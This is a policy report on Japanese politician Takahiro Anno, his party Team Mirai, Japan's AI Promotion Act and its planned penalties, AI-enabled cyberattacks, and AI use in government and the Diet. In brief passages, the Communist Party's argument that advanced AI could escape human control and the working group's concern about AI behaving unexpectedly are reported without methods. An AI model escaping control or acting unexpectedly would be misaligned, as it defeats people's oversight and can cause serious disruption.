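# Takahiro Anno on AI governance and Japanese AI policy

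## Takahiro Anno, Team Mirai and Japan's AI law

Takahiro Anno (安野貴博, born 1990) is a Japanese AI engineer, company founder and science fiction writer who leads the political party Team Mirai ("mirai" means "future"). He has sat in the House of Councillors, the upper house of Japan's parliament, the Diet, since 1 August 2025. The party wants to use AI and other digital technology for economic growth, public services and politics. Japan passed its first comprehensive law on AI two months before he took his seat.

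Anno studied engineering at the University of Tokyo, in the laboratory of the deep learning specialist Yutaka Matsuo, and graduated in 2014. After working at the Boston Consulting Group, he ran BEDORE, a chatbot company that started in 2016, and two years later he co-founded MNTSQ, which supplies AI tools for legal work to firms such as Mitsubishi Corporation and Hitachi. He also wrote a novel about automated driving, *Circuit Switcher*, which won a prize in the Hayakawa SF Contest in 2021 and was published the following year. In 2022 he finished a degree at the Royal College of Art in London, and on his return he joined a working group on legislation at the Digital Agency, the government body in charge of public IT.

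Anno first ran for office in July 2024, as an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo. He came fifth with 154,638 votes (about 2.3%). He founded Team Mirai on 8 May 2025, and in the upper house election that July the party received 1,517,890 party-list votes (2.6%) and won one seat, which Anno took.

The party grew a good deal in the lower house election of 8 February 2026, though it remains small. Japanese voters cast two ballots, one for a party list and one for a local candidate. Team Mirai received 3,813,750 party-list votes (6.66%) and 156,853 constituency votes (0.28%), according to the official count in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *衆議院議員総選挙・最高裁判所裁判官国民審査結果調* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported 3.97 million votes and 6.9%, which matches the sum of the two ballots. That sum double-counts anyone who chose the party on both, so the party-list figure is the better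 measure of the party's support.

Those votes gave Team Mirai 11 of the 465 lower house seats, all from the party lists. With Anno's seat, one of 248 in the upper house, the party has twelve members in the Diet. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) of Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi won 316 lower house seats on the same day, more than two-thirds, and can pass a bill there without Team Mirai's help. Anno therefore has to persuade the government to adopt his AI proposals. He can question ministers, sits on the upper house's special committee on the digital society and AI, and can occasionally strike a bargain. In December 2025, Team Mirai voted for the government's supplementary budget after reaching an agreement with the LDP on digital transformation.

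### The AI Promotion Act

The law's full name is the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology. Japan had earlier seemed to be heading for stricter rules. In February 2024 an LDP concept paper called for new regulation of large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products run, and in May a white paper from the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team did the same. A year later the government's expert study group had dropped the idea. It preferred to rely on existing laws for each sector and on voluntary measures by companies. A new law would give the government a central body for AI and a way to collect information, but no legal sanctions.

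In *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS before the Act passed, Hiroki Habuka gave several reasons for Japan's turn to lighter regulation. AI risks are complex, and nobody can yet assess the safety of advanced models well. The new Trump administration was loosening American rules. The LDP had also lost its majority in October 2024, which made ambitious legislation hard to pass. Habuka found the lighter approach reasonable because, in his view, AI mostly amplifies existing risks and existing law already deals with many of them. His conclusion depends heavily on that premise, which fits fraud or defamation, offences that AI makes easier to commit. It fits less well if a model enables a harm that no ministry supervises, because under a sector-by-sector system nobody would be responsible for acting.

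The cabinet sent the bill to the Diet on 28 February 2025. The Act has 28 articles in four chapters, and ten of the articles concern the government's own AI headquarters, according to the table of contents in the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025). Most of the Act organises the state, and comparatively little of it constrains anyone else.

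The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*, an overview of the Act as passed, places the AI Strategic Headquarters at the top of the Act's structure. The prime minister chairs it, every cabinet minister belongs to it, and it can ask other public bodies for the cooperation it needs. Below it is the AI Basic Plan, in which the cabinet decides what the government will do to promote AI research and use. The plan draws on the Act's list of basic measures, which includes research funding and shared facilities, recruitment, education, and a part in writing international rules.

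The government must also draw up guidelines for the proper development and use of AI, in line with international norms. The guidelines are soft law, meaning the state expects companies to follow them but does not punish those that don't. The headquarters adopted them on 19 December 2025.

Under the Act, officials can collect information, analyse cases in which AI has damaged people's rights or interests, study countermeasures, and then guide or advise the businesses involved. Businesses must cooperate with the government's measures. According to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers, this duty in Article 7 is in effect the only provision that addresses companies, and the Act contains no penalties.

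If an image service keeps producing material that injures people, officials can investigate, ask the operator for information and advise it to change its product. The operator has a legal duty to cooperate. If it refuses, the Act provides no further measures, and any further action has to come under the criminal code or a law covering that industry, or through a victim's own lawsuit. The government intended the Act to work this way, as a supplement to existing statutes.

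One Asia Lawyers warn companies against assuming they can ignore the subject. In their reading, soft law sits in a layer alongside the Act and sets the working standard, through the December 2025 guidelines and the separate AI Guidelines for Business, whose version 1.2 appeared on 31 March 2026. This arrangement may not last. A review clause in the Act's supplementary provisions requires the government to take further measures if they prove necessary, and the second Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 14 July 2026, commits the government to active and constant review of the whole system, including the Act.

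### The government's case, and what the law leaves out

The government justified the bill on the grounds that Japan was behind in AI and that the Japanese public was uneasy about it. The evidence is in the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*. Private investment in AI in 2023 was about $67.2 billion in the United States, $7.8 billion in China and $3.8 billion in Britain. Japan ranked twelfth with about $0.7 billion, roughly one percent of the American figure. The outline also includes survey results for four countries.

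| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies that use generative AI in their work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

The figures on use come from a Japanese government survey in a 2024 white paper, and those on trust come from a 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG. These figures were the evidence in 2025, and were already old for a technology that changes so fast. They explain why the government wanted the law, but they don't show how many Japanese people use AI at the end of 2026.

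The Act answers the first complaint much more fully than the second. More than three-quarters of Japanese respondents wanted regulation, but the Diet passed a law whose stated ambition is to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Respondents who said AI "needs regulation" were not necessarily asking for fines, and guidelines backed by official inquiries are a kind of regulation. Still, only 13% thought the existing rules were sufficient, and the Act leaves most of the enforcement to those rules.

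The weakness matters most for deliberate misuse. A large company with customers and a reputation in Japan has good reason to follow official advice, but someone who makes sexual deepfakes for money has none, and an overseas service with no office there has very little.

Members of the upper house saw the gap before the Act passed. On 27 May 2025, the House of Councillors Cabinet Committee adopted a supplementary resolution, a list of requests to the government about how to carry out a law. Such resolutions are political commitments without legal force. In its twenty-item *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), the committee asked the government to police deepfake pornography strictly under existing laws, especially where it uses images of children, to put more pressure on website operators to delete illegal material, and to reduce the burden on victims who file complaints. It also asked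 the government to work out which measures would be effective for overseas operators and companies that disregard official guidance, and then to take them.

In the same resolution, however, the committee asked officials to protect trade secrets and to avoid excessive burdens or disclosure demands when they investigate companies. It also asked the government to weigh the benefits of AI as well as its risks. If new risks emerge that existing laws and guidelines cannot handle, the committee said, the government should consider risk-based regulation, in which the strictness of a rule depends on the size of the danger. Binding rules therefore remained possible, and the debate since then has been about whether such risks have emerged.

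In the first item, the committee asked the government to promote research from the standpoint of AI alignment, which it described as making AI operate in line with human ethics, values and purposes. This request is unusual in a parliamentary document of this sort, and the committee attached no budget, deadline or responsible agency to it. Elsewhere it asked the government to study the effect of AI on jobs and inequality, to support Japanese-language models, and to make sure that efficiency gains in public offices do not become an excuse for careless staff cuts.

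The Diet passed the Act the next day, 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June. (The Cabinet Office's overview gives the year as Reiwa 6, or 2024, evidently a slip for Reiwa 7.) The provisions on the headquarters and the Basic Plan took effect on 1 September. Anno had founded his party less than three weeks before the vote and did not win his seat until July. He therefore had no vote on the Act and no part in the committee's resolution, so his views on the law have to be drawn from his statements about it.

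### Where to find Anno's views

Anno's questions in the Diet are the firmest evidence of his views. They are officially recorded with his name and the date, and a minister has to reply. As Team Mirai's only upper house member, he gets little time there, so his questions show what he chose to press the government on. But a member can ask about a danger to find out what the government is doing, without wanting a new law against it. His votes are simpler to interpret, because the party's vote in that house is his vote. The party's eleven lower house members speak for themselves and for the party, so their speeches are not evidence of his personal opinion.

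Interviews and press conferences are better sources for Anno's reasons because they give him room to explain himself, but an editor has chosen the published extracts, which are often translated. The Asia Times profile, for example, quotes him at the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan on 5 March 2026, where he said his party's first theme was to "invest boldly for the future", naming AI, autonomous vehicles, robotics, universities and research institutions. The same article compares Team Mirai's technocratic approach to that of Singapore's ruling party and suggests that AI agents will ease Japan's shortage of software engineers. It doesn't attribute either remark to Anno, though a hurried reader could easily think he made both.

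Anno's online posts don't go through an editor, and they are often the earliest sign of his position on an issue. They can also be the least settled statements of his views. In June 2025 he questioned in a post whether public insurance should keep covering some asthma medication, and eight days later, after heavy criticism, he apologised. The post wasn't about AI, but the episode is a reason to check whether he has repeated or withdrawn a view before treating a single post as his policy.

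Team Mirai's manifesto is less certain evidence of Anno's own views. The party keeps it online, where anyone can propose changes, so a given line may have started with a colleague or a member of the public. Campaign material calls for the same caution. In its July 2025 election bulletin, the party promised to double incomes through new industries and science, and to draw out the potential of every industry with technologies such as AI. As leader, Anno has to answer for such pledges, and he probably agrees with most of them, but they establish only what the party has promised. A party position is also his own if he has argued for it in the Diet or in an interview, but his view remains unknown on subjects that only the manifesto covers.

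## Promoting AI, regulating it and defending against its misuse

A government can promote AI by funding research and making it easier to try out new products. It can restrict the companies that build AI or the people who use it. It can also protect society against misuse, for example by making power companies and town halls harder to attack. Anno has publicly argued for promotion and defence. His view on binding rules for AI developers is much harder to establish. The government is preparing to add such rules to the AI Promotion Act.

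### Investment and easier experiments

Anno's case for promoting AI is mainly economic. In an email interview that HuffPost Korea published on 26 August 2026, he listed investment in AI and other new industries among the policies he wants to carry out, alongside lower social insurance premiums and support for families. He also said that stagnant productivity is the root cause of rising prices, and that investment in AI, robots and automated driving would increase what the economy can supply. We can't infer from these answers how strictly he would regulate AI, because a state can invest in an industry and also require it to report accidents, as governments do with medicines.

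Some government advisers think that promoting AI requires new rules. Seven members of the Regulatory Reform Council, an advisory body in the Cabinet Office, published a joint opinion on 29 June 2026. In *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*, Takafumi Ochiai, Makiko Nakamuro, Michiko Ashizawa and colleagues (2026) complain that officials can take years to decide whether a new AI service is legal, while large foreign companies start offering similar services through their chatbots without settling the question. They also write that a ministry won't allow a trial until a company has shown that its product is safe, which the company can't do without the trial. Japan has a "regulatory sandbox", which lets companies run trials under special arrangements, but the responsible minister told a lower house committee in April that approval takes about eight months on average.

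The seven members want rules that state the required result and let companies choose how to achieve it. They also want new or stricter rules where the risk justifies them, and stronger enforcement and sanctions, so that companies that obey the law don't lose out to those that ignore it. Their programme is meant to get AI into use faster, and it includes more regulation in some places. Anno did not sign it and it is not evidence of his views, though much of it would suit a politician with his aims.

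### Penalties under the AI Promotion Act

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had dropped its plans for strict AI legislation by 2025 but has since moved back towards binding rules. In the LDP's *AI White Paper 2.0*, published in May 2026, the party's AI subcommittee asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for "bad-faith operators" that ignore official requests under Article 16, the part of the Act on investigations and guidance. The subcommittee argued that Japan can no longer wait for a serious accident before it starts work on a law. It also asked the Cabinet Office to keep examining whether companies whose AI is especially important to society should have to report on their safety arrangements.

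The government set up a working group in October. According to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026), its task was to address the risk to human life if people misuse high-performance AI or the AI behaves unexpectedly.

The group's first draft, of 11 November, appears in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Officials sorted AI systems by whether they exceed a certain level of performance, and risks by whether they are on a short list of especially serious ones. They saw a strong need for binding rules only where a high-performance system carries a listed risk. In other cases, they would keep to existing laws and guidelines.

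A week later the group presented a fuller outline, which 日本時事新聞 reported on 19 November. The outline lists the risks that people use AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and that AI behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. Companies offering sufficiently capable AI would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer official requests for information. The government could recommend measures and then order them. The outline also gives a larger role to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government's body for evaluating AI models.

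The group calls the penalties "indirect". Neglecting safety would not itself be an offence, but a company that then refused to report to the government or follow officials' instructions would face punishment. The group rejected regulation of AI development or use as such. It said compulsion was needed partly because some businesses, which it did not name, had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16.

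*Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill with penalties on 27 November. According to *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), the maximum penalties would be a fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) and, for individuals, a year in prison, and officials could inspect companies with inadequate safety measures. If those figures are right, the fine is small for a large AI company. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. The inspections and orders would probably matter more than the fine.

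AI companies disagreed about the plan when the working group consulted them. Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient, and supported binding rules and government supervision for the developers of the most advanced models. Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that companies must fulfil before releasing a model. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the rules to work the same way wherever a provider is based, since otherwise the burden would fall on companies in Japan.

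The news reports on the working group and the draft bill do not quote Anno, and his career as an engineer and company founder is not enough to tell whether he supports the penalties, opposes them, or wants different rules. If the government submits the bill, his vote on it in the upper house will be firmer evidence.

Anno talked about DeepSeek, a Chinese generative AI, in an online discussion with Masaaki Taira of the LDP, then digital minister. A set of notes titled *Takahiro Yasuno x Digital Minister Taira* ("Yasuno" is a misreading of Anno's surname) is weak evidence of Anno's view of regulation. An AI system summarised the conversation without recording who said what, so the proposals in the notes may be Taira's. The notes include a worry that the Chinese government could access data on servers in China, and a warning against tightening Japan's rules too far on its own. They also include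 a proposal to shift the emphasis of policy from "AI safety" to "AI security", meaning protection against hostile states and attackers.

The other occasion was a meeting of the upper house's special committee on the digital society and AI on 8 July 2026, where Anno said he had three questions about AI. J-CAST News reported the first, which was about jobs. The official minutes are needed to establish what the other two were about, including whether either concerned regulation.

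### The Communist Party's alternative, and the smaller harms

The Japanese Communist Party wants much tighter restrictions than the LDP does. On 17 June 2026, as the special committee on which Anno sits discussed a personal data bill, the party's Mikishi Daimon argued that the government should legislate against human rights abuses involving AI and not leave prevention to companies. According to the party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, the bill would let organisations pass on sensitive information such as medical histories, with names attached and without consent, for producing statistics, which includes AI development.

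The Japanese Communist Party's members of the Diet went further on 1 October, asking the government to press the United States, China and other leading countries to pause or ban the development of frontier models, and to seek an international agreement on regulation and monitoring. Within Japan, they wanted the state to supervise AI developers, large corporate users and major investors, and wanted an independent body to assess the most advanced systems. They argued that advanced AI could escape human control and that large companies could use AI in ways that damage jobs, rights and the environment.

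The Communists want the law to stop or slow the development of the most capable models, while the working group wants development to continue, with legal intervention when a company offering such a model fails to cooperate.

The working group would leave copyright and deepfakes to existing laws and guidelines, while the Communists want action on both. The Liberal Democratic Party takes a middle course in its white paper. It asks the Cabinet Office to demand explanations from AI services that frequently produce infringing material, including information about their training data, and wants further discussion of whether performers need a new law to protect their voices. In the HuffPost Korea interview, Anno raised automated disinformation, which can involve deepfakes, but treated it as a question of national defence. He did not discuss copyright or the victims of deepfake pornography there.

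### Anno's cyber warning in 2026

Anno has been most specific about cyberattacks. In April 2026 it emerged that Claude Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, could find large numbers of unknown weaknesses in major software without human guidance. Anthropic held back the general release for security reasons, but it could not stop another developer from building an equally capable model.

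That month Anno told the Diet that models with "Mythos-class" attack capability might spread within a few months. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, meaning that the developer publishes its parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run or change it. On 6 October, according to ITmedia, Anno wrote on X that GLM-5.3 seemed to be nearly Mythos-class and that his forecast had in effect come true. He added that data leaks were occurring one after another and that Japan needed to respond quickly.

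Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Anno spoke, which fits the timing of his forecast. The forecast also depends on how well the model performs on security tasks compared with Mythos. Anno is qualified to judge AI models, but he was assessing his own prediction, and he wrote only that the model "seems" to be nearly at that level. An independent comparison of the two models on the same tasks would be much better evidence, and until one is available, the forecast is plausible but unconfirmed.

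Attacks on Japanese companies, local governments and public infrastructure became more serious from late September, but they do not confirm it either. The LDP's headquarters for AI and digital policy met on 13 October to hear from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合 AI使ったサイバー攻撃でアンソロピック幹部から聴取* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the headquarters' head, Takuya Hirai, said it was extremely likely that attackers had used AI. Even if Hirai was right, the attackers could have used a different model.

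These doubts affect Anno's forecast more than his advice. Organisations need time to find and repair the weaknesses in their systems. Even if GLM-5.3 turns out to be somewhat weaker than Mythos, a country that has hurried will have made useful repairs a little early, whereas a country that has waited is already exposed if the model is as strong as Anno thinks.

### Defending against cyberattack and disinformation

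Anno was calling for stronger defences before the autumn attacks began. When HuffPost Korea asked him how an AI engineer sees national security, he said the debate tends to centre on visible things such as equipment and troops, while the real front is also expanding quickly into cyberspace and people's perceptions. He said AI has made cyberattacks cheaper and easier, and has made it possible to automate the spread of false information. He wanted Japan to devote an appropriate share of its defence resources to these less visible fields, but did not say how large that share should be or what should receive less.

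In October he discussed practical measures in a video interview with the business magazine Toyo Keizai, recorded on the 21st and published on the 23rd. According to the magazine's headings, the worst of the attacks using new AI models is still to come, and organisations should consider planned shutdowns, which means deliberately taking systems out of service. Two other headings cover what the state should do nationally and why it should strengthen the public bodies responsible for defence.

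The magazine also highlights the pay gap between those public bodies and private companies. A government that pays its security specialists much less than companies do will struggle to hire people able to protect its systems, however good its strategy is.

Another complaint in the interview is that "white-hat hackers", security researchers who look for weaknesses so that the owner can repair them, have much less freedom to act in Japan than in other countries. A researcher who tests somebody else's system without permission can break the law even with good intentions. More freedom would allow more people to look for flaws, but it could also let intruders claim afterwards that they were only testing. Any reform would have to settle what researchers may test and how they must report what they find. It is unclear from the headings which limits Anno would lift.

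The interview ended with a discussion of the future of "active cyber defence", in which the state tries to detect and disrupt attacks before they cause damage.

The LDP had proposed several similar measures in a white paper in May. It wanted AISI to grow, with the British institute as its benchmark, and to offer high and flexible salaries to technical experts from Japan and abroad. It wanted the National Cybersecurity Office to start checking the systems of government agencies and critical infrastructure immediately, without waiting for a new cyber law to take effect, and to plan with companies how to share information during an attack. It also proposed a joint scheme of tests and exercises for banks. Anno and the governing party appear to agree on much of the defensive programme. He is well placed to press ministers on whether they are carrying it out.

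### What Japan can do about a foreign open-weight model

If GLM-5.3 is as capable as Anno believes, it is a hard case for any Japanese law. Its developer, Z.ai, is in China, and anyone who has downloaded the parameters can run a copy without the company's help or knowledge.

Under the current Act, Japanese officials can ask Z.ai for an explanation but can't make it answer. At the working group's first meeting, members noted that Article 16 is written for cases where someone has already been harmed, and asked whether officials could demand a report when there is only a risk of harm. Publishing a model's parameters does have one advantage, because AISI can then test the model itself without asking the developer for access.

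The amended Act would give the government more power over Z.ai as a company. The working group wants to cover foreign AI services that are used enough in Japan to pass a certain level, and Faisal lists DeepSeek among the companies in scope. If enough people in Japan used an online service run by Z.ai, the government could demand reports from the company and order safety measures. Such an order would be harder to enforce in China, and at the October meeting members warned that if Japan can't enforce its rules abroad, domestic companies will bear most of the burden.

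The amendment would do much less about downloaded copies of a model. A criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on a private computer isn't offering a service, so the new duties wouldn't apply, and the police would have to rely on ordinary criminal law. Z.ai also can't add a safeguard to a copy that someone has already downloaded.

Companies that build the model into their own products fall in between. The working group is reluctant to give them the full set of duties, on the grounds that the original provider should already have made the model safe. That is sensible when the provider is a company that obeys Japanese law, but not when the provider ignores the law or when nobody knows who made the model, a problem members had raised in October. Google asked for the same safety standards to apply to every provider, whether or not its model is open-weight, which would close part of this gap.

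A licensing rule would require a company to get the state's permission before it releases or offers a powerful model. Japan could use one to keep GLM-5.3 off domestic cloud services and out of commercial products. But attackers overseas would ignore the rule, while Japanese security teams would obey it and might lose a useful tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems. Licensing works best in the developer's home country before the model's parameters are published, because nobody can recall them afterwards. GLM-5.3's developer is based in China and has already published the parameters.

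This is the best argument for the Communist Party's diplomatic approach. The party accepts that Japan cannot avert the danger alone. An agreement that included China could prevent the release of a more dangerous successor to GLM-5.3, though it would not affect the copies already in circulation. The United States and China would have to accept limits on a technology in which they are competing, and there would have to be a way to check that both complied.

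Better defences work regardless of who built the model or where the attacker is. If a hospital has repaired a weakness, no AI system can use that weakness to get in. Anno's emphasis on defence therefore makes sense for models that are already public. But small towns and businesses have few specialists, and an attacker needs to find only one gap. Software repairs also do not protect against the chemical and biological attacks on the working group's list, and there is no equivalent repair for disinformation.

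Defenders also need warning, and the few months that Anno spoke of in April would be more useful if developers had to tell governments what a new model can do before releasing it. The working group's outline requires companies to report serious harm once it has occurred. It also lets officials demand information when they suspect that harm is likely, but they will not know to ask if they have never heard of the model's abilities.

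## AI in government offices and parliament

Anno argues that the state should use AI for clerical work, such as answering routine enquiries or checking the wording of a bill, and for collecting and summarising what citizens think. His party has built tools for both. A state can also let AI make decisions about particular people, such as whether a family receives a benefit. Anno supports automatic benefit payments, but there is no known statement from him on when an official must decide a person's case.

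In an interview broadcast on 26 July 2026, Anno said AI could reshape the role of government and change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, according to News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*.

### Answering the public

The government launched Govbot, a chatbot for questions about national and local services, in March 2024. Users choose from 17 topics or type a question, and the system looks for a match among answers that ministries wrote in advance. Development and operation have cost 540 million yen in a little over two years, according to a 5 December television report by テレ朝NEWS, *5.4億円の行政相談システム AI活用1時間で作成できたと問題提起* (2026).

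Anno said he strongly agreed with Govbot's aim, but that it makes little use of AI's abilities and gives a lot of wrong information. In late November he built a rival chatbot in about 75 minutes during a livestream, mostly by telling an AI system aloud what he wanted. When he asked the chatbot how to get a passport, it replied quickly but gave an out-of-date fee. After he let it search the web, it gave the correct fee. He said this would free officials from updating the list of answers, and that even municipalities with little money could offer such a service. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which runs Govbot, told the programme it was too busy to comment.

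The livestream is good evidence that Govbot's design is out of date and that a better prototype can be built cheaply, but weak evidence that the two systems are equivalent. The 540 million yen includes the cost of running a public service for more than two years, while Anno had little time in his 75 minutes to test accuracy or security. His chatbot's first answer also contained the kind of mistake he had criticised in Govbot. Web search makes such mistakes less likely, but it can turn up another town's rules or an old page. A fairer test would put the same few hundred questions to both systems and have officials mark the answers.

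In its manifesto's 2025 chapter on daily life and administration, Team Mirai complains that public bodies fix every requirement of an IT system at the start, so small changes become expensive and new systems can arrive a year after the law has changed. The party proposes a team of about ten engineers at the Diet, paid from its public subsidy, to build prototypes early and publish the code. It also wants public offices to adopt AI guides for visitors more quickly.

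### Checking the law for outdated rules

Before he entered politics, Anno belonged to a Digital Agency working group. The agency's minutes show that the group was already discussing experiments in using AI to help draft laws in October 2023.

His office has made the subject its policy goal for October to December 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *チームみらいが党の目標「OKR」を公開 10〜12月期の77項目、「達成」4件・「順調」44件* (2026), the office had AI read every Japanese law and found several dozen provisions that may need amending because they predate digital services, such as requirements to do something "in person" or "in writing". The office plans to publish the list, collect opinions from the people affected, and ask in the Diet that the government regularly check all laws with AI itself.

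The government already does something similar for new legislation. The Digital Agency's *令和7年度「法制事務における生成AIの活用等に関する技術検証」報告* (2026) describes four AI tools that the agency tested or developed during the previous fiscal year. They include a chatbot that searches the drafting manuals and a tool that checks draft laws for pre-digital rules. Anno wants to extend such checks to all existing law and keep repeating them.

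AI is well suited to finding these phrases, but deciding which to remove takes a different kind of judgement. A rule that someone must appear in person may cause a pointless journey, or it may let an official notice that a relative is pressuring an elderly applicant. The plan by Anno's office to hear from the people affected is therefore important.

### The seven-party plan for the Diet

Anno and the LDP's Masaaki Taira, the former digital minister, jointly lead a study group on AI and democracy with 18 members from seven parties. On 7 July 2026 the study group issued a proposal for reforming the Diet's own working methods, and on 24 July Anno announced that they had delivered it to the presiding officers of both houses. It is a compromise between seven parties, so he may want more than it contains. It has six items:

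1. Diet staff would use AI to summarise material, check the consistency of draft laws, prepare likely questions and answers, and take minutes of internal meetings. The Diet's websites would become easier for AI systems to read.
2. The Diet would publish more documents digitally and send far fewer by paper and fax.
3. Members, ministers and officials could use computers and tablets, with an internet connection, in plenary sessions and committees.
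4. Members who could not attend because of childbirth, caring duties, illness or disability could take part remotely, and perhaps vote. The group wants attendance in person to remain the rule.
5. Screens would replace paper handouts and cardboard charts in debates.
6. Various other procedures would go online. Citizens could submit electronic petitions, signed using My Number, Japan's personal identification system. The Diet currently accepts petitions only on paper.

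Most of this is ordinary digitisation, and AI is central only to the first item. In that item, the group asks for guidelines requiring a person to make the final check of anything AI produces, along with usage logs and training. It cites confidentiality, accuracy and political neutrality as the reasons. This is the clearest rule on human checking that Anno has endorsed, but it applies only to AI use inside parliament.

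The group left open whether the Diet should use Gennai, the government's generative AI service for about 180,000 officials, or a separate system for the legislature. On 30 October the Digital Agency began testing a tool on Gennai that drafts ministers' answers to Diet questions, according to 日本時事新聞's *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援 デジタル庁が源内で試行開始 来年1月の通常国会で本格提供* (2026). The tool also predicts follow-up questions and looks for contradictions with earlier answers. If opposition members prepared their questions on the same service, they would need a guarantee that ministries could not see their drafts. A separate system would avoid this problem, but the Diet would have to pay for it.

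The third item has made some progress. On 29 October Anno shared an NHK report that the LDP had drafted a plan to allow tablets in the plenary chamber, with only a long cheer, "うおおおおお", as comment. The draft would restrict the devices' communication functions, according to J-CAST ニュース's *安野貴博氏、自民の本会議場タブレット案に「うおおおおお」 7月には超党派で提言* (2026), so it offers less than the seven-party plan. Japan is late to allow such devices, since 40 of 53 parliamentary chambers in OECD countries already did so in both plenary and committee meetings in 2019, by the study group's figures.

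### How the party collects opinions

Anno calls his approach to consultation "broad listening". Politicians have long been able to broadcast one message to many people. He argues that AI now makes it practical for them to listen to many people too, because it can organise more opinions than any politician has time to read. The engineer Shoto attended a talk Anno gave in December 2025 and described the method in *Colab Conf* (Shoto, 2025) as a cycle in which the party gathers opinions, works with the public to turn them into better proposals, publishes the results, and starts again.

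The party's oldest tool is its manifesto on GitHub, a website where programmers work on shared code. The party accepts or rejects each proposed change in public. According to Shoto, Anno's team received more than 100 proposals in 15 days during his 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo and accepted about 85. The drawback, according to the notes, was that GitHub limited participation to a technical minority.

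Readers can ask a chatbot about policies in the party's manifesto. If they disagree with one, the chatbot helps them turn their objection into a proposal, which they can then follow. According to HuffPost Korea, the party's AI exchanged about 25,000 questions and answers with voters. That figure measures use rather than requests for changes, since many people who ask about a policy don't want to change it. Anno told the publication that the party had revised its manifesto in response to citizens' proposals even during an election campaign, but he did not say how many revisions began with the chatbot.

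The third tool, Mirai Gikai ("Mirai Parliament"), explains bills before the Diet in plain language and lets people submit opinions on them. The party aims to publish its position on every bill there, with brief reasons, on the day of the committee vote.

Team Mirai offers these tools as models for the state. Ministries already invite public comments on draft rules, and the party proposes using AI to sort the replies in its manifesto chapter on digital democracy. AI would also interview citizens, gather views from social media and video comments, map the arguments, and moderate online debates. But the party says AI is something to "use", and that humans should make the final political decisions.

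The party's foreign example is Join, a Taiwanese petition website where the government must formally reply to any proposal that 5,000 people support. By the party's figures, citizens have made about 10,000 proposals since 2015, of which about 350 reached the threshold and about 170 influenced policy. Much of Join's strength comes from the duty to reply, which doesn't depend on AI. Without that duty, a Japanese ministry could still ignore the results, even if it had excellent software.

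### From an opinion to a government answer

Anno told HuffPost Korea that the party had based Diet questions on opinions sent to Mirai Gikai, obtained answers from the government, and influenced policy as a result. He did not name a bill, minister or date, and HuffPost Korea repeats the claim in its own commentary without giving an example. Readers therefore cannot use the interview to trace any citizen's opinion to a government answer.

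The party has since set a standard for such cases. A Diet member's office can claim to have influenced the government if a minister or official commits to something in the Diet, a committee includes the point in a supplementary resolution, the responsible department answers a request, or the idea appears in a government document. The commitment must be new and specify what the government will consider, where and when, so a routine promise to "consider" something doesn't count. The office also has to record which AI interview led to which Diet question. One lower house member is aiming for a "second" success on transport and infrastructure, which implies the party already counts a first.

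This is a demanding test, and by 30 October the party had not yet applied it to any of the twelve offices. It had collected and published 2,741 opinions towards a target of 10,000 by the end of December. It also aimed to put every top-priority bill of the session through its full cycle of listening and revising, but reported zero percent progress on that goal. Only one month of the three had passed.

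In a post on 22 October, Anno acknowledged that the party had shown the public how to submit opinions and what it decided, but that the process in between had "remained a black box". The party now plans to publish videos of the meetings where it decides how to vote.

### One person, many opinions

Anno also concedes that one person can currently file many opinions on Mirai Gikai. Suppose 10 opponents of a bill file 50 opinions each, while 300 supporters file one each. A summary that counts opinions rather than people would show more than 60% opposition, although only about 3% of participants oppose the bill.

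The problem extends beyond Mirai Gikai. The party's manifesto mentions organised efforts to make an opinion look like the majority view in public comments, and the seven-party study group listed mass posting among its subjects when it began in October 2025. Generative AI makes such manipulation easier, because one person can produce fifty differently worded opinions in minutes, and a filter that looks for identical text will miss them.

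Anno proposes solving this by connecting Mirai Gikai to identity checks through My Number. The platform could then detect that the 500 opinions came from 10 people. It could still accept all 500, since one person may have several useful points to make about a long bill, and count the people separately. HuffPost Korea's phrase for the aim is "one person, one opinion", but Anno spoke only of dealing with problems such as mass posting.

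Identity checks would not make the participants representative. The 310 people in the example chose to take part, and they may be younger, angrier or more comfortable with computers than the general public. An organisation could also ask 500 members to submit the same view under their real names. They would be real citizens with a right to be heard, but the party would learn little from them about what the wider public thinks. It would need a random sample for that, which a poll can provide.

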